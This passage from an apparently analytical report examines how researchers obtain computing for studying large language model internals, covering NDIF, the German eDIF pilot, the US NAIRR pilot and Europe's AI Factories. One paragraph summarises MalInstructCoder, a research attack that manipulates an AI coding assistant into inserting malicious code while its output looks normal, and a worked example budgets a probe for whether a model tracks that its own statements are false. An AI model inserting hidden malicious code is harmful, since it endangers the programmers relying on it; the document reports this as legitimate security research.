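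DeepSeek R1 takes less memory than Llama 3.1 405B, despite having more weights, because DeepSeek released it mostly at 8 bits per weight. Together the two models need 1,481 gigabytes, so NDIF's H200 node can hold either one but not both. This suggests that a "hot" model is in GPU memory and ready for experiments, while a "warm" model's weights are in storage and the server loads them on request.

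NDIF could run a trillion-parameter model if its developer released it at 4 bits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.6, because the model would take up less than half of the H200 node's memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' November ranking, would not fit on the node even at 4 bits. At 16 bits, it would leave no more than 40 gigabytes free across five H200 nodes, so in practice it would need six of Delta's eight. The next three models in the ranking are small enough for NDIF to run any one of them at 8 bits.

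The hardware could therefore run newer models than the ones featured. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and was 17 months old by June 2026, whereas the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by three to seven months. A researcher who used only the featured models would be studying models well behind the frontier. The service covers more than these four, however. An earlier version of the home page showed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the 2021 model GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell, and NDIF was already offering to load other models on request.

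### Loading models on request

In the fall of 2025, NDIF introduced a pilot of hot-swapping, in which the server removes one model from its GPUs and loads another that a user wants. NDIF aimed to let users run any model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It also sought out people who study training checkpoints.

The wider choice of models means longer waits for users. NDIF's announcements include no figures for these waits, but the speed tests in the previous section allow a rough estimate. In those tests, Llama 3.1 70B loaded in 44 seconds, or about 3.2 gigabytes per second. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1 would take three and a half minutes and Llama 3.1 405B a little over four. If the server first had to download the 405B model at one gigabyte per second, the wait would be more than thirteen minutes longer.

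The delays would be worst if two researchers wanted different large models at the same time. Suppose one sends patches to Llama 3.1 405B and the other to DeepSeek-R1, and their requests alternate. A server that took requests in order would spend almost eight minutes loading models for every two experiments, each of which might run for a few seconds. It could save most of that time by collecting the requests for one model and running them together, but then the other researcher would wait for the whole batch to finish.

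Small models are quick to swap. A checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and would load in about four seconds, so a researcher could compare thirty checkpoints with a little over two minutes of loading. Otherwise, she would have to download 420 gigabytes of weights to her own machine.

### Who can use NDIF

According to *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded machines are for research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They create an account through CILogin, which lets people sign in with their university credentials. NDIF's sign-up page describes all its models as "open for public use", which seems to conflict with the US requirement unless it only means that registered users can choose any model. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware, regardless of affiliation.

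NDIF first offered Llama 3.1 405B in a pilot that accepted applications until the end of December 2024. Participants got free access in return for testing the system. In February 2025, NDIF added two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, to support ARBOR, a joint project of several laboratories on how reasoning models work.

In October 2025, NDIF released a public test version of Workbench, a website where people can run experiments on its models without writing code. One of its tools is the logit lens. A model normally turns activations into token probabilities only after its last layer, but the logit lens applies that step to activations from earlier layers. With the Louvre sentence, a user could see at which layer "Paris" becomes the most probable next word.

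Such a display is easy to overinterpret, because later layers may not use the activations the way the logit lens decodes them. In a course by Northeastern's Bau Lab, students use Workbench to reproduce a published result. They also design an experiment to distinguish the main hypothesis from each alternative explanation the course lists, such as a quirk in how the model splits words into tokens.

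The training program is meant to bring in people from outside computer science. NDIF runs it with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges. The grant plan includes online modules, course materials and workshops around the country. NDIF's *Get Involved* advertises workshops for undergraduate and graduate students. A 2026 conference poster, *NDIF*, recommends the tools to neuroscientists, who cannot record or alter the activity of a whole brain in fine detail but can do both with a language model.

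### What researchers have done with it

NDIF reports more than 110 published papers by researchers using NDIF and NNsight. This is evidence that people use the tools, but it isn't a measure of how much research on large models NDIF has made possible. NNsight can also run small models such as GPT-2 on a laptop, so many of these papers may not have needed NDIF's machines. NDIF gives no breakdown by model size. It has also built software to catalog papers "citing or using" either system, and if the figure comes from that catalog, some of the papers may only mention them.

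*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) used NDIF to study what a large model does with its layers. Most of its main experiments were on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token and adds it to a running total, called the residual stream, which the next layer reads. In principle, later layers could build on the results of earlier ones and solve a problem in steps.

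To test this, the group ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with one layer skipped, and checked how much the later layers changed what they added. If *d* is what a later layer adds in the normal run and *d*′ is what it adds after the skip, the measure is

relative change = ‖*d*′ − *d*‖ / ‖*d*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. A value of 0 means that the later layer did exactly what it had done before. The group recorded the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because some layers might matter only in rare cases.

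Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the computations in later layers a good deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, though it affected next-token prediction about as much. In another version, the group skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. For most layers in the second half, skipping then had almost no effect. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

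The group also expected models to use more layers on harder problems, but found no sign of this on competition mathematics of varying difficulty or on questions that require several facts in sequence. They then compared two independently trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family, one shallow and one deep. Layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, as if the deeper model had spread similar computation over more layers.

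Most of these measurements use ten word problems from a set of grade-school mathematics questions, so they are better evidence about arithmetic than about language models in general. The group did find the main results in other Llama and Qwen models. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on four A6000s, so the work was possible without NDIF, but not for respondents in the 2024 survey who had four gaming cards. In July 2025, NDIF published a tutorial that reproduces the main figures, so a student with a laptop can now rerun and vary the experiments.

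Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied models as large as Llama 3.1 405B in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They used NNsight, and Bau is a co-author, but they don't specify in their description of the models whether NDIF hosted them. The 405B model would have been too big for most laboratories. Even after the group rounded its weights to 8 bits, it took up 405 gigabytes, too much for four 80-gigabyte A100s.

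The group wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked the model what one of them believes a container holds. In one story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, so the right answer about Carla's own container is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and has tea, so the answer is "tea". The group copied activations at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first prompt.

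If those activations contained the answer itself, the model should have switched to "tea". Llama 3 70B did so when the group patched layers after the 56th. But when they patched layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. The patch had carried over the answer's position, first rather than second, and the model then looked up the first drink in the story it was reading. The group calls this a lookback.

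They repeated each experiment on 80 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Because the stories were so uniform, a model might rely on order more than it would in ordinary text, so the group also tested another set of stories and found the same mechanism. They also report results for Llama 3.1 405B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The lookback appears in the Qwen model, so it isn't limited to very large models, but nobody could have known that without examining the larger ones.

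### The eDIF pilot in Germany

European researchers need an American affiliation or collaborator to use NDIF, so a group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tried running a copy of NDIF's software for them, with help from the NDIF team. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which was part of a master's program and ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The group chose 16 researchers in seven countries from 29 applicants, partly for their expertise and partly because their experiments would fit on the hardware.

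The server had eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. It hosted GPT-2 and the two imitations of DeepSeek-R1 that NDIF had added for ARBOR.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Chips assigned | Memory on those chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 GB | 1 | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 GB | 2 | 96 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 141 GB | 5 | 240 GB |

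The weights took up about 157 of the server's 384 gigabytes of memory, but all eight chips were in use. Two models could not share a chip, so GPT-2 occupied a whole A6000 while needing about half a percent of its memory. Experiments need some spare memory for activations and gradients, but GPT-2 does not need the rest of a chip for them. The group also had to find out by trial and error how many chips each model required. A shared server saves a lot of hardware when many people use one large model, but much less when they want several small ones.

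Requests were sparse at first and peaked at more than 700 in one day in late June. That averages one every two minutes, a light load if most experiments take seconds. A full map of the Louvre sentence would need over 300 patches, so two researchers sending each patch as a separate request could have produced most of that day's traffic. The server processed most requests successfully but sometimes froze, and errors increased when it was busy. Some experiments crashed when accessing the weights of a model split over several chips.

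The most common complaints included slow downloads, which sometimes took as long as 30 minutes. The 70-billion model has 80 layers with 8,192 activations per token, so saving the output of every layer takes 1.3 megabytes per token. For 10,000 tokens, about twenty pages of text, this comes to 13 gigabytes, which would take half an hour to download at 7 megabytes per second. A researcher can avoid the problem if she does the analysis on the server and saves only the result. Participants wanted more help with this, such as compressed outputs and the ability to train sparse autoencoders remotely. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into simpler components, and training one takes activations from a very large number of tokens.)

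Participants rated the system an average of 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback. The fractions would fit six respondents, split three, two and one. Because the respondents were few and were chosen for their interest in the project, their ratings are weak evidence of how other researchers would judge the service, and their reports of specific faults are more useful.

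Participants in the pilot had free access to a 70-billion-parameter model, but they mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, both of which fit on a gaming graphics card. Some may have been debugging their code or avoiding the crashes on split models. Still, their choices suggest that limited hardware is not the only reason so many interpretability papers study small models, and that better access would not by itself move most researchers to large ones.

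### Running the service on a supercomputer

eDIF could have expanded by moving to one of Europe's university supercomputers, which have far more memory than the Ansbach server. Friedrich-Alexander University (FAU) in Erlangen let the group try this on eight AMD MI300X chips with 192 gigabytes each, for a total of 1,536 gigabytes, more than NDIF's H200 node has.

Switching from Nvidia to AMD chips was one of the easier parts. NDIF's software was written for Nvidia chips, but it relies on PyTorch, which supports both. The group replaced Nvidia's library for communication between chips with AMD's equivalent and made some other small changes.

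Permissions caused more trouble. NDIF's software comes as a set of Docker containers, each of which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker normally runs with administrator rights (root access). This is fine on a private server, but on a supercomputer a user with root access could read or damage other people's work, so FAU didn't allow it. The group had to switch to Apptainer, a container system that works without root access but lacks several of Docker's features. They rewrote the parts of the software that build the containers, start them together and connect them, replacing some of these parts with simple scripts. They left out the monitoring tools to save time.

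The time limits on supercomputer jobs were a more basic problem, which better container software would not fix. A user normally requests a number of chips for a fixed period, waits in a queue, runs the job and gives the chips back. That works well for training a model or processing a dataset, but NDIF needs to keep its model in memory because a request can arrive at any moment. When a job reaches its time limit, the model is removed from memory, and researchers can't use it until another job starts and reloads it.

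NDIF itself runs on a supercomputer, so the problem can be solved. The difference seems to be the agreement with the computing center. NCSA is a partner in NDIF and provides particular nodes for it, while FAU helped eDIF without a formal agreement. A public computing program that wanted to support this kind of research would therefore have to set aside some machines permanently instead of only granting GPU-hours, the usual unit of computing time. It would also have to accept that those machines would sit idle when nobody was sending experiments.

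When Heithoff and colleagues wrote up the pilot in August 2025, the participating institutions had agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected pilot users. The group was negotiating with Heilbronn University for access to a cluster of H200 chips and planned to add European models such as Teuken, from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes. It had applied for a grant to develop tools that require little or no programming, but had only begun talking to possible funders for the service as a whole.

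## How the US National AI Research Resource allocates computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) grants researchers computing time, and recipients load their own models and set up their own experiments. NDIF, by contrast, keeps one copy of a model running for many people to use. NAIRR supports AI research of every kind, including work on crop pests and cancer treatment, so people who study model internals compete with many other fields for the same chips.

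### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million center

The idea for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) goes back to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to a task force on how such a resource should work. The task force held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. In its final report, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

Congress did not provide that money, so NSF started with a pilot that relied mostly on existing federal machines and donations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the agency 90 days to launch it, and it opened in January 2024. In its launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, NSF presented the pilot as a proof of concept that would attract the investment needed for a full version.

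Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations joined the pilot at the start. According to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*, Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia gave $30 million in support, including $24 million in computing. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer. Voltage Park, a cloud company, later added one million GPU-hours on H100 chips, according to NSF, equivalent to running about 114 chips nonstop for a year.

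The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*), but it continued. On September 1, 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

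The award is $7 million a year. Under NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the center can use the money to build a single web portal, coordinate the organizations that supply machines and data, train and support users, and set up a forum for user feedback. It can also prepare to take over the pilot's day-to-day work from the separate teams that do it now. It can't use the money for research projects, for buying or running the hardware that researchers use, or for competitions to fund such hardware. NSF will review the center after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years if funds allow.

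Other NSF money does pay for hardware. Through the pilot, for example, the agency helped Purdue University add 84 H100 chips to its Anvil supercomputer, according to *Investing in the Future of Research*, from ACCESS, NSF's older program for allocating supercomputer time. The operations center may make those chips easier to find and use, but money for more of them has to come from a different budget.

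### From a three-page proposal to a machine

Maytal Dahan, one of the center's leaders, presented the application process in January 2026 using slides by three colleagues. As Dahan, Michael and colleagues explain in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026), a research request goes through six steps:

1. The applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time of year. She has to work through an eligible organization in the United States, though most resources don't require citizenship. The proposal covers the scientific goal, the computing needed, any technical help needed and the team's experience.
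2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month.
3. A committee with a representative of every resource provider matches the approved projects to machines. It can change the amount or the machine.
4. The applicant hears the outcome within three months.
5. She gets access to the machine, which takes another one to three weeks.
6. She uses the time within 12 months, reports on progress and makes the results public.

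Reviewers look at how well the project fits NAIRR's priorities, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and has the right experience, and whether the project needs NAIRR's resources. They also check the estimate of computing time. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025), by Michael and Middelkoop of the university network Internet2, advises applicants to "show your math" and gives examples of good and bad requests.

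In one good example, the applicants had measured that one training run of their model took about 500 hours on an A100. They planned 200 runs, 100 on A100s and the rest on a type of Intel chip, so the A100 part came to 100 × 500 = 50,000 GPU-hours. In a bad example, the applicants asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cited earlier experiments that had used between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but did not say how many such experiments they would run.

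Nearly four months can pass between the proposal and the first experiment, about as long as the best open-weight models trail the closed ones. A researcher who applied when a model came out might not be able to load it until its successor was available. Since 2025, the pilot has also offered start-up grants, which require only an online form and take about two weeks to approve. They last up to three months, cover a single machine and cap computing time. They seem the better choice for a first look at a new model.

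### What 50,000 GPU-hours can do

Requests have no fixed upper limit, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, announced that its researcher Chinmay Hegde would receive 50,000 GPU-hours on NCSA's Delta supercomputer, the same amount as in the good example. That is enough to keep just under six GPUs busy for a year.

How much research an allocation supports depends on the size of the model. The table is based on the H100 machines of the Pittsburgh supercomputer Bridges-2, each of which has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. It assumes that a model too big for two chips takes up whole machines, and that every hour the researcher holds them counts against her allocation.

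| Model | Bits per weight | Chips held | How long 50,000 GPU-hours last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 1 | 5.7 years |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 2 | 2.9 years |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 8 | 260 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 16 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 | 24 | 87 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | 72 | 29 days |

The 12-month deadline would arrive long before the hours ran out for the two smaller Llama models. The number of machines would be a bigger constraint than the hours for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits, because the experiment would need nine of the ten H100 machines on Bridges-2.

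Many interpretability experiments use very little computing. The ten minutes of patching needed for a full map of the Louvre sentence come to less than one GPU-hour, even with four chips. A grant of 50,000 GPU-hours would pay for tens of thousands of such experiments. Most of the time would instead go to holding the model in memory while the researcher read her results and decided what to try next. (Training probes or patching would not change this much, but fine-tuning a large model or training sparse autoencoders on it could use up a grant quickly.)

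In April 2025, Katie Antypas, who directed the NSF office in charge of the pilot, listed lessons from its first year. She said that access to computing "may need to be faster and more interactive" and that the largest projects might need several providers to work together (*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas, 2025).

### Whose machines researchers use

Most of the federally supported machines belong to university supercomputing centers. In January 2026, the largest groups of recent Nvidia chips were at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (608 on its Vista system), NCSA in Illinois (456 on DeltaAI) and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (136). Including smaller groups at Pittsburgh and Purdue, there were 1,360 H100-generation chips in total, along with at least 904 older A100s. NAIRR shares these machines with researchers from other programs.

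Companies donate the rest. By the end of March 2025, Antypas counted 266 projects on agency resources and 172 on industry resources, with some projects using both. In both September 2025 and January 2026, three of the six cloud services, those of Nvidia, Amazon and Google, were "on pause", possibly because the providers had already committed all the computing they had promised. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, a 2024 call for proposals, had warned applicants that resources might disappear from the catalog for that reason.

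### Closed models through a text interface

The pilot also included closed models from the start. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. It offered up to $250,000 more in credits or ChatGPT accounts for applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic let ten climate change researchers use Claude through its API.

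All of this was black-box access, which is enough for a researcher who only needs a model's answers. Michael and Middelkoop's slides list OpenAI's GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost 1.25 cents, so the full $1 million credit would pay for 80 million questions. An auditor could use them to measure how often the model gives dangerous advice and how much the wording of a question affects its answers.

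OpenAI tied its larger donation to safety, but Anthropic's went to climate researchers, who presumably wanted to use Claude rather than study it. A request for OpenAI tokens that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent was also for using a model rather than studying it. It was for $16,000 worth of GPT-4o for a public data service with a million monthly users, though it gave the monthly cost as $1,335 instead of the correct $1,375. Both companies were still listed as providers in January 2026.

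### Projects on safety and interpretability

By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF, or about 900 research teams and educators, according to Bruch. Neither count separates out projects on interpretability, safety or auditing. Even an accurate count of those projects could understate the number of researchers involved, because NDIF is itself a NAIRR project and many people run experiments through it.

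For the first round of requests, in early 2024, NSF gave preference to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". In the broader call a few months later, safety was one of 13 focus areas. By September 2025 there were six areas, and the first combined AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust". Research on model internals therefore fits a named priority, but so does chemistry research that uses AI to find new materials.

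NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects, two of which concern how AI models work or fail. One is NDIF. In the other, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette developed an attack called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal. They found that this was possible, which means that a programmer can't judge such an assistant only by whether its code seems to work.

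Hegde's 50,000 GPU-hours went to a project on editing vision-language models, which process both images and text. Editing changes what a trained model does without retraining it from scratch, so it requires access to the weights. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes how doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI to test the accuracy and robustness of compressed language models. This work is relevant to the many academics who can use a large model only if it has been compressed by rounding its weights.

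NSF chose most of these examples for publicity, so they don't show how common such projects are. But they show that researchers studying safety questions have obtained substantial computing time, and that at least some used it for work they could not have done through a chat window.

### Whether auditors can apply

US-based nonprofit auditors are eligible on the same terms as universities. Startups and small businesses can apply if they have a federal grant. The rules for other companies are less clear. Dahan and colleagues write only that commercial entities "may be eligible", and individual providers can set their own conditions.

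The other requirements would cause auditors more difficulty. Recipients have to make their research products openly available, which an auditor can do if she tested a downloadable model on her own initiative but probably can't if a client insists on confidentiality. NAIRR also publishes each project leader's name and affiliation with information about the allocation, so an audit could become public before it was finished.

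The matching committee includes representatives of the companies that provide resources, and an auditor might not want OpenAI or Anthropic to see her proposal to test their models. She can avoid this by requesting only government-funded machines and asking the organizers to hide her proposal from nongovernment partners. But then she can't use the donated credits for closed models, and would have to pay for access to those models herself.

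NAIRR doesn't pay salaries. It expects applicants to have other funding for the research, which has become harder to rely on. Beginning in April 2025, NSF terminated many grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Government Executive, some of these grants funded work on deepfake detection and other AI topics. A laboratory that lost its grant could still win computing time but might no longer have the staff to use it.

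### Law and budget

NAIRR still lacked its own authorizing law in mid-2026. Members of Congress first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent, in July 2023. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. Their version invites companies to share the cost, according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025). By June 2026, the full House Science Committee had approved the bill, according to the committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

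Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version on April 29, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. In June, lawmakers proposed a third route, a broad AI bill that would also establish NAIRR in law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the same bill would override state AI laws for three years. That is far more contentious than providing computing to scientists, so the bill may not help NAIRR's chances.

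An authorizing law would prevent a future NSF director from dropping NAIRR, but Congress would still have to fund it through yearly spending bills. NSF received $8.75 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027, President Trump asked for $4 billion and a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The full House committee then advanced its bill, but the Senate committee had not announced a schedule by late May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*. Even the House figure would cut NSF's budget by 20%, and NSF made the operations center's funding conditional on the money being available.

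### Whether NAIRR is too small

People who think NAIRR is too small can cite the funding its task force recommended. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, put NSF's investment in the pilot at $30 million and industry donations at $80 million a year. Even if NSF had spent all $30 million in one year, the total would be $110 million, about a quarter of what the task force wanted annually. The value of the donations is uncertain, because Red Hat Research Quarterly, a software company's magazine, later put them at about $100 million without giving a yearly rate.

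Demand also seems to exceed supply. The pilot began with 35 projects, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. By April 2025, it had received more than 600 requests and approved 350, according to Antypas, though some of the others may have failed on their merits or still been under review. OpenMined, a nonprofit partner of the pilot, mentions requests for 100 million GPU-hours in *One Year In*. If the 2,264 A100s and H100-generation chips on the January 2026 list ran continuously and served nobody else, they would supply 19.8 million GPU-hours a year. The comparison is rough, because OpenMined doesn't specify the type of chip and the pilot had other machines. A large number of requests is evidence of need rather than supply, although OpenMined takes the 100 million as a sign that enough computing is available.

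But the pilot's figures leave out much federal spending. The supercomputers that NAIRR uses have their own budgets, and NSF is putting about $457 million into a new computing facility led by the Texas center. The facility should begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and will support much more than AI. The gap between the task force's plan and actual public spending is therefore smaller than comparing $2.6 billion with $35 million suggests.

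The main argument for pooling donations is that it was possible. The task force's proposed average of $433 million a year would be about 5% of NSF's 2026 budget and 11% of the budget that Trump requested for 2027. It is also much more than the roughly $245 million that NSF's research computing office awarded in the 2024 fiscal year. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects, while a program that waited for that money would probably have supported none by now. Antypas also argued that companies contribute a wider range of tools and expertise than the government could offer alone.

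I find this convincing as a defense of how NAIRR started, but less convincing as a plan for the next five years. Companies can pause a donation or restrict it to subjects they like. They are also an awkward source of support for people who audit their products. Federal machines don't have those drawbacks, but the new center can't buy any.

For research on internals, reserving a few machines for a shared service like NDIF could help more than a large increase in GPU-hours. Two of the Pittsburgh machines could keep Llama 3.1 405B loaded at 16 bits all year, using about 140,000 GPU-hours, which is less than the total of three grants the size of Hegde's. With a larger budget, the service could also host the biggest open-weight models, but not closed models, because the companies in the pilot have offered only credits and accounts rather than weights.

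## How Europe's AI Factories and Britain's AI Research Resource allocate computing

Europe and Britain, like NAIRR, mostly give researchers time on a supercomputer and leave the rest to them. But Europe distinguishes more sharply between companies and academics. A start-up can get approval for 50,000 GPU-hours in four working days, while a university group may wait up to three months for access. Britain has fewer access routes but one very large machine, which its AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for safety research.

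### What an AI Factory is

An AI Factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI work, plus staff and services to help people use it. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg, runs the program with 37 participating countries. *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a EuroHPC JU slide deck, lists data storage, programming facilities, training and a single contact point for applicants among the other parts of a factory.

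An antenna is a smaller center that connects organizations in its own country to a factory elsewhere. Belgium applied for a full factory and got an antenna instead, linked to the supercomputers LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany.

The EU and the participating countries are jointly funding the factories and antennas, with a combined investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC. Very little of that is for the 13 antennas. The EU is contributing €55 million to them, or about €4 million each, according to European Newsroom.

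It is hard to tell how many of these centers are operating. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*, the program's main page, listed 19 factories and 13 antennas as "established" in December 2026, but doesn't distinguish finished ones from those under construction. In July, EuroHPC described itself as still "overseeing the implementation" of the 19 factories. Belgium's antenna was expected to offer its full services by September, according to Belnet's *AI Factory Antenna connects Belgian organisations to European AI infrastructure*. The plan also includes 15 new AI-optimized supercomputers and one major upgrade. Austria was still looking for a supplier for its new machine in the spring, with bids due on 14 April, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “AI:AT* (2026).

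EuroHPC's general supercomputers are separate from those 15 machines, and several of them are new. JUPITER is running and ranks fifth in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). LISA, an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo, entered the same ranking in November. Sweden's Arrhenius opened in September (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Greece's DAEDALUS opened in October, and EuroHPC JU (2026) places it among the world's top 50.

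A factory can start work before its new machine arrives because EuroHPC has accepted applications for time on existing supercomputers since April 2025. Applicants choose a machine from EuroHPC's list and don't have to use the one in their own country. Whether a suitable machine has time available therefore matters more to them than the number of open factories.

### Four ways to apply

EuroHPC offers three routes for industry and a separate one for science.

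| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours | Length of grant | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground | Start-ups, small companies and beginners in industry | A small amount | 1 to 3 months | Access in 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and small companies that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | Approval in 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | More than 50,000 | Up to 12 months | Two cut-off dates a month, then an evaluation |
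| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, research institutes, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research | Depends on the machine | 6 months | Access within a month of a cut-off date |

The two quick routes are first-come, first-served. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), staff check that applicants are eligible and their projects technically feasible, but don't rank them. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* adds expert support from the chosen factory. A panel of experts selects the recipients of grants above 50,000 GPU-hours, which are listed in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. These larger grants run for 3, 6 or 12 months, according to Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency.

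Small and medium-sized AI companies pay nothing for computing time. Larger companies can buy it at commercial rates, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

Academics face a slower process. EuroHPC JU's (2025) call for science projects requires a technical review and a peer review of the project's excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its plan. The 2026 cut-off dates were up to 63 days apart, so a researcher who just missed one could wait about three months for access, compared with nearly four months in NAIRR's worst case. Projects that already have EU research funding skip the evaluation and get priority.

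A university group that only wants to try something out can get computing time faster through EuroHPC's general supercomputing program. Applications for the program's Benchmark and Development grants are due on the first of every month and decided within three weeks, according to IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center. Benchmark grants last 3 months and Development grants last 12.

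EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps the industrial routes at 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time and the AI science route at 25%. Because these are caps, neither group has a guaranteed minimum. The countries that host the machines keep a separate share for their own users. Industry's main advantage is speed. A small company could start examining a new open-weight model the week it came out, while a university group might still be waiting for its next application deadline.

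### An interpretability project on 50,000 GPU-hours

A Fast Lane grant is the same size as Hegde's NAIRR grant, but lasts three months instead of twelve. To use all of it, a team would have to run about 23 GPUs continuously.

Suppose the team wants to know whether Llama 3.1 405B tracks internally that a statement it is making is false. They collect conversations in which the model makes true and false statements, train a probe on its activations, and then patch activations to find out whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Assume that:

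- the model runs at 16 bits on 16 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and every hour the team holds a chip counts against the grant;
- processing one token takes two arithmetic operations per weight, the usual rule of thumb;
- each chip manages 100 trillion operations a second, about a tenth of its maximum, because research code is rarely efficient.

The cost of a batch of runs is then

GPU-hours = 2 × weights × tokens / (operations per second × 3,600).

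| Work | Amount | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect activations for the probe | 200,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens | 450 |
| Patch each of the 126 layers at ten positions in 1,000 conversations | 1.26 million runs of 1,000 tokens | 2,835 |
| Keep the model loaded while the team works | 16 chips for 8 hours on 65 working days | 8,320 |
| Total | | 11,605 |

The project would use less than a quarter of the grant, so the team could repeat it on three more models of the same size. The grant would also cover keeping the model loaded around the clock for three months, which would take about 35,000 GPU-hours, and the runs in the first two rows could use the same chips overnight. A sparse autoencoder would take more GPU-hours. Computing the activations for eight billion tokens of training text would alone take 18,000.

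Europe's machines use different chips. Leonardo's original chips have 64 gigabytes of memory each, and 16 of them could still hold the model, but they are a generation older and would run the patches more slowly.

### Who could use the European routes

EuroHPC JU limits the industrial routes to applicants from industry, so a university group would have to use the science route. That route is for research that relies on AI models "as part of their research workflow", which seems to fit a biologist who uses AI to study proteins better than a computer scientist who studies the AI itself. But the call also names large language models as a focus, so a project on their internals should have a reasonable chance.

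A small auditing firm would qualify for the industrial routes, which are free for small companies "for innovation purposes". Developing a new test for deception fits that description, but a routine audit for a paying client is harder to present as innovation. The firm could use the science route only as a partner in an EU-funded research project.

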